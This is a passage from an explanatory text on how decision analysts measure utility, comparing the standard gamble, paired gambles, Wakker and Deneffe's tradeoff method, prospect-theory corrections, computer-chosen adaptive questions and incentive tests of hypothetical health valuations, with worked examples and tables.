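| 24 years in A matches [24 healthy years, ?, death] | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| ? years in A matches [24 healthy years, p, death] | 27 years | 0.60 |
| 24 years in A matches [? healthy years, p, death] | 28 years | 0.79 |
| [24 years in A, 0.35, death] matches [24 healthy years, ?, death] | 0.17 | 0.49 |
| [24 years in A, 0.35, death] matches [? healthy years, 0.35, death] | 11 years | 0.46 |

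A student whose preferences fit the theory would answer 24 years to the second and third questions. The three standard-gamble utilities differ by up to 0.19, while the two paired-gamble utilities differ by 0.03. Bleichrodt and colleagues found no significant difference between the paired methods on this calculation, but when they allowed the utility of life years to curve, the paired methods also differed significantly.

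Even a close match would not prove that the paired answers are right, because the same distortion could affect both. Wakker and Deneffe point out that lottery equivalents reduce the effect of distorted probabilities but don't eliminate it, because the analyst still divides one stated probability by another. If the students treated a probability of 0.17 as 0.24 but judged 0.35 correctly, the utility in the fourth row would be about 0.70 instead of 0.49. Andreoni and Sprenger found that expected utility theory works well away from certainty, which is a reason to trust the lower figure, but Kahneman and Tversky had found clear violations at small probabilities.

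### The tradeoff method

Peter Wakker and Daniel Deneffe removed the probabilities from the calculation. In their tradeoff method, which the Prince experiment later used, the analyst chooses two sums, r and a larger sum R, and a starting sum x₀ above both. The client states the x₁ that makes [x₁, p, r] as good as [x₀, p, R], and then the x₂ that makes [x₂, p, r] as good as [x₁, p, R]. Each time, she decides how much more she must win in one case to make up for getting r instead of R in the other.

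Let s be the weight she gives to the first outcome of each gamble and t the weight she gives to the second. Her first answer implies

s × u(x₁) + t × u(r) = s × u(x₀) + t × u(R),

which rearranges to

s × [u(x₁) − u(x₀)] = t × [u(R) − u(r)].

Her second answer gives the same equation with x₁ and x₂ in place of x₀ and x₁, so

u(x₁) − u(x₀) = u(x₂) − u(x₁).

The analyst never needs to know the weights s and t, so distorted probabilities do not bias the measured utilities. The weights can even be those of an event of unknown probability, such as an election result, or of a word like "probably". They only have to stay the same from one question to the next, and s has to be greater than zero.

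Suppose r is 0, R is 4, x₀ is 9 and p is 0.5. The table compares two clients with the same square-root utility curve. One weights the two outcomes equally, and the other gives the better outcome a weight of 0.4.

| Client | x₀ | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 9 | 25 | 49 | 81 | 3, 5, 7, 9 |
| Better outcome weighted 0.4 | 9 | 36 | 81 | 144 | 3, 6, 9, 12 |

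The second client asks for larger sums, but both sequences are evenly spaced in utility, so both give the correct curve. A certainty equivalence question would mislead the analyst about the second client. The client would give about 43.6 as his certainty equivalent for [144, 0.5, 9], and the analyst would place that sum halfway between 9 and 144 in utility, when it is 40 percent of the way from 9 to 144.

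The fixed sums must lie outside the range being measured, because many people seem to weight an outcome differently depending on whether it is the better or worse one in its gamble. If the second client had started from x₀ = 1, the 4 would have been the better prize in [1, 0.5, 4] and the worse prize in every later gamble. His first step in utility would then have been smaller than the rest. Under prospect theory, the sums in the sequence must also be all gains or all losses.

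The Stanford experiments also equated differences in utility, but they relied on an event that subjects treated as an even chance. Wakker and Deneffe argue that a person may think an event is as likely as not and still give the better outcome of an even gamble less than half the weight, in which case the Stanford utility curves exaggerate risk aversion.

### Two operations and an election

Wakker and Deneffe tried the method on 54 students and medical residents, who imagined that they had one of two diseases and had to choose an operation before anyone knew which disease it was. If they had one disease, the common operation would give them 5 more years of life and the new one 2. If they had the other, the common operation would give them 6 years, and they stated how many years the new one would have to give for the two operations to be equally attractive. Their answer replaced the 6 in the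 next question, for four rounds. Wakker and Deneffe deliberately gave only vague information about how likely each disease was, to test the method under difficult conditions.

Forty-one people gave usable answers, which averaged 11.3, 17.0, 23.1 and 31.5 years. The steps grew from about 5 years to more than 8, so later years were worth somewhat less than earlier ones. In a second experiment, 42 finance researchers and economics students answered questions about investments whose returns depended on an election, and 36 of them gave usable answers. Participants in both experiments then answered certainty equivalence questions over the same range. Most of those in the second experiment and 20 in the first also answered probability equivalence questions.

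| | Life years | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Halfway point in utility, by the tradeoff method | 46% of the way up the range | 47.5% |
| Halfway point in utility, by certainty equivalence | 39% | 46% |
| Probability stated for the tradeoff method's halfway point | 0.70 | 0.56 |

A straight utility curve would put the halfway point at 50 percent. If expected utility theory held, the first two rows would agree and the last row would be 0.5. Every difference was statistically significant except the one between the tradeoff method and certainty equivalence for money.

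An analyst who used only the older methods would conclude that the utility of life years is much more curved than the utility of money. With the tradeoff method, the two curves are about equally bent, so people's extra caution about their lives must come from something else. Wakker and Deneffe suggest that the certainty effect is stronger for life years. The experiments are consistent with that but can't confirm it, because nobody had an independent measure of the participants' utilities and the tradeoff questions always came first.

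### What chaining costs

The tradeoff method uses each answer in the next question, which Wakker and Deneffe acknowledge is a disadvantage. If random errors are independent and of equal size, the accumulated error grows with the square root of the number of questions, so the error in the ninth answer will be about three times the error in the first. With real payments, subjects can also profit from inflating early answers, unless the experimenter uses a procedure such as Prince.

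Chaining does less harm in the tradeoff method than in midpoint chaining, where a client who underweights the better outcome makes a systematic error in every round. In the tradeoff method, this bias cancels, as does the tendency to pay too much attention to the outcome being adjusted, provided that it is equally strong in every question. Random errors do not cancel, but the analyst can look for them by repeating the sequence with different fixed sums. If the analyst replaces 0 with 0.25, the first client in the example should need 4 replaced with 6.25 to make [25, 0.5, 0.25] as good as [9, 0.5, 6.25]. With these new sums, [49, 0.5, 0.25] should then be as good as [25, 0.5, 6.25].

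A more serious worry is that people may answer by habit. Sixteen of Wakker and Deneffe's 81 subjects added the same amount each time. Anyone who does this appears to have a straight utility curve, whatever their preferences are. About a fifth of the students in the later Prince experiment also had perfectly straight curves, so part of the evidence that utility is nearly linear may come from people doing easy arithmetic. Certainty equivalence questions have a similar weakness, since 20 of the 81 subjects answered them by calculating expected payoffs. Wakker and Deneffe's method also doesn't cancel errors in how people perceive sums of money, which are central to noisy-perception models.

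The method also has practical drawbacks. Wakker and Deneffe's subjects found its questions harder at first than the standard ones. The analyst needs one more answer to get the same number of utilities and can't choose where the sequence will end. The outcomes must also come in fine gradations, so the method works for money or years of life but not for a short list of illnesses.

*Equal Tails* (2015) proposes a way to keep the older questions while removing much of the distortion, by giving every option in a question the same range of outcomes. For example, the analyst could replace a sure 49 with a gamble that pays 49 with a probability of 0.8, 100 with a probability of 0.1 and nothing with a probability of 0.1. He then asks which q makes [100, q, 0] equally good. Under expected utility theory,

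q = 0.1 + 0.8 × u(49).

The client in the previous section treats every probability between 0 and 1 as a quarter closer to 0.5, and his true utility for 49 is 0.7. The standard question gave 0.77 and the paired question 0.60. If he applies his distortion to the chance of getting at least each sum, he treats the 0.1 chance of 100 as 0.2 and the 0.9 chance of at least 49 as 0.8, leaving 0.6 for exactly 49. The new gamble is then worth 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.62 to him. He answers 0.66, because he treats a probability of 0.66 as 0.62, and the formula gives the correct utility of 0.7.

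The result is exact because this client's distortion is uniform except at the two ends of the scale. Real distortions are less regular, but *Equal Tails* reports an experiment in which the modified versions of certainty equivalence and lottery equivalents both gave results consistent with the tradeoff method. The modified lottery equivalent also suits outcomes that have no natural quantity, such as illnesses.

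### Correcting the answers afterward

An analyst can also keep the familiar questions and correct the answers. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001) proposed formulas for doing so in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility*. They still wanted advisers to recommend the option with the highest expected utility, but they used prospect theory to infer a client's utilities from her answers.

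Suppose a person finds a sure $80 as good as a gamble with a 0.5 chance of $200 and otherwise nothing. The analyst then asks what chance of winning the $200 she would need to give up a sure $80, and she says 0.70. With u($0) = 0 and u($200) = 1, the usual calculation gives u($80) = 0.5 from the first answer and 0.7 from the second.

The correction assumes that in the reversed question she takes the sure $80 as her reference point. If u stands for u($80), the gamble offers her a gain of 1 − u and a loss of u. Let w⁺ and w⁻ be the weights she gives to the probabilities of gains and losses, and let λ be the number of times more heavily she counts a loss than an equal gain. At indifference,

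w⁺(p) × (1 − u) = λ × w⁻(1 − p) × u,

and therefore

u = w⁺(p) / [w⁺(p) + λ × w⁻(1 − p)].

For the weights, the analyst uses a formula that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992:

w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ).

Their median estimates were γ = 0.61 for gains, γ = 0.69 for losses and λ = 2.25. With these values, a 0.70 chance of a gain has a weight of about 0.53, and a 0.30 chance of a loss has a weight of about 0.33. The corrected utility is 0.53/(0.53 + 2.25 × 0.33), or about 0.42.

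In the certainty equivalence question, the correction takes $0 as the reference point, so she sees no losses and u($80) is the weight of a 0.5 chance of a gain, which is also 0.42. Her two answers, which looked contradictory, therefore fit a single utility. In the 2001 experiment, the correction also removed the discrepancies between the two methods in people's actual answers.

### When the average does not fit

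Tversky and Kahneman's values are medians, and an adviser's client may be very different from the median person. If a client follows expected utility theory exactly and demands a 0.70 chance, their utility for $80 is 0.70, and the correction would wrongly lower it to 0.42.

Such people may not be rare. Harrison and Swarthout (2016), in *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory*, studied students who faced real gains and losses. Despite the way the payments were framed, most of the students behaved as if they were judging the net amount they would receive rather than the gross loss. If a client does this but still distorts probabilities in the usual way, her answer of 0.70 implies a utility of about 0.53. But Harrison and Swarthout's subjects faced explicit losses, and people may find it harder to notice that they have started to think of a hypothetical sure $80 as their own.

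The Murcia experiment was a harder test of the average correction because it included paired gambles. For 24 years in state A, the three standard-gamble utilities were between 0.60 and 0.79 before the correction and between 0.40 and 0.47 after it. The corrected values are close to the 0.46 from the paired question about healthy years, which the correction does not change. But the paired question about probabilities gave a utility of 0.49, and the correction raises it to 0.70, well above the other four. Bleichrodt and colleagues suggest that their students overweighted small probabilities less than Tversky and Kahneman's subjects had.

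The experiment made 60 comparisons between pairs of methods, across both states of health and all three durations. Before correction, 44 showed a significant difference. A correction using borrowed average values reduced this to 33. Fitting prospect theory to the Murcia data instead left only 15, although the researchers had chosen the fitted values to bring the five methods as close together as possible. No theory they tried eliminated all the differences.

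The 2001 paper recommends its correction for cases where the analyst can't work through the biases with the client in person. This limit seems reasonable. An average correction can improve the average utility for a group, such as patients in a survey, even if it makes some individuals' utilities worse. An adviser with one client can do better by asking enough questions to find out how the client weights probabilities and losses.

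### Letting a computer choose the questions

Measuring those weights takes extra questions, which tire clients. In *Dynamic Experiments for Estimating Preferences* (2013), Toubia, Johnson and colleagues reduce the burden by having a computer choose each question based on how much information it is likely to add.

Suppose an analyst knows that a client's utility curve is either a straight line or a square root, so that her certainty equivalent for [100, 0.5, 0] is either 50 or 25. The analyst would learn nothing by offering her a choice between this gamble and a sure 10, because she would take the gamble in either case. Offering her a sure 35 instead would show which curve she has, if she chose without error.

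The program applies this principle to three unknowns at once: the curvature of a person's utility, the distortion of probabilities and the strength of loss aversion. It starts from typical values for all three. After each choice between two gambles, it finds the combination of values that seems most probable, allowing for the chance that the person chose carelessly. It then selects the next pair from a long list, picking the one that should narrow the range of plausible values most. A sequence of 16 two-way choices can branch into 65,535 possible questions, so the researchers calculated them all in advance and the program only had to look up the next one.

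Toubia and colleagues compared this procedure with three fixed lists of gambles, adapted from a study of Vietnamese villagers. People recruited online first said what they would pay for eight gambles. Then 125 of them answered the 16 computer-chosen questions, and 128 marked the row in each fixed list where their preference switched. The researchers used each person's estimated values to predict the eight prices.

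| | Computer-chosen questions | Fixed lists |
|---|---|---|
| Median error in predicted prices | $8.40 | $12.83 |
| Average time | 2.95 minutes | 3.26 minutes |
| Average estimate of loss aversion | 1.7 | 4.6 |

The error was about a third smaller with the computer-chosen questions than with the fixed lists, and the difference in time was not significant. But the choice of questions may not explain all of the improvement, because the researchers also estimated people's values differently. For the computer-chosen questions, they used a statistical method that pulls each person's unusual values toward the group average. They calculated values for the fixed lists directly from each person's three switching points, so a single careless mark could produce an extreme result.

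A parallel experiment on how people value delayed payments suggests that the statistical method mattered. The researchers used that method for both procedures there, and the errors were almost identical, at $17.31 and $17.43. People still finished the computer-chosen questions faster, in 2.4 minutes on average instead of 4.0.

The prices are also an imperfect standard, since people's prices for gambles can contradict their choices. And the program assumes a particular formula for the utility curve. If a client's curve bends one way for small sums and the other way for large ones, no values will make the formula fit, and the program will choose questions that refine a wrong description. The tradeoff method needs no formula, so an analyst with time could use it first to find the curve's general shape.

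### Which methods people use

None of the new methods has replaced the old ones everywhere. Experimental economists often use lists like those in the comparison above, because they are quick and subjects can complete them on paper or online. To separate utility from distorted probabilities, researchers either fit a formula such as prospect theory's to the choices or use the tradeoff method, which needs no formula for utility.

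In 2005, Bleichrodt and colleagues still gave probability equivalence and certainty equivalence as the main examples of methods for measuring utility in decision analysis. They said that analysts usually interpreted the answers using expected utility theory, without correction, and that most applied decision analyses concerned health.

*Hypothetical Bias in the SG and TTO* (Baillon, Bleichrodt and Granic, 2026) reports that the common methods in medicine are the standard gamble and the time tradeoff. In the time tradeoff, which is unrelated to Wakker and Deneffe's method, a person states how many healthy years are as good as a longer time in ill health. If 18 healthy years are as good as 24 years in some state, and every year counts equally, the state has a value of 0.75. There is no gamble, so distorted probabilities can't affect the answer, but if later years are worth less to the person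 than earlier ones, 0.75 is too low.

Both methods rely on imaginary choices, because researchers cannot give subjects extra years of life. Baillon and colleagues tested whether this matters, using a scoring rule called the Bayesian truth serum, which rewards answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted. Under certain assumptions about how people form their predictions, honest answers earn the most. They asked 498 Dutch students and 1,298 members of the American public the same questions with and without this incentive. The incentive changed neither individual choices nor the overall values for either method.

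In the American experiment, the researchers also introduced default answers to create a bias that the incentive might correct. The defaults shifted the results of the time tradeoff but not those of the standard gamble. This supports asking hypothetical questions about health, though it does not establish that the answers are free of other biases. A person can give a sure outcome too much weight and still answer honestly, so a reward for honesty gives her no reason to change her answer.
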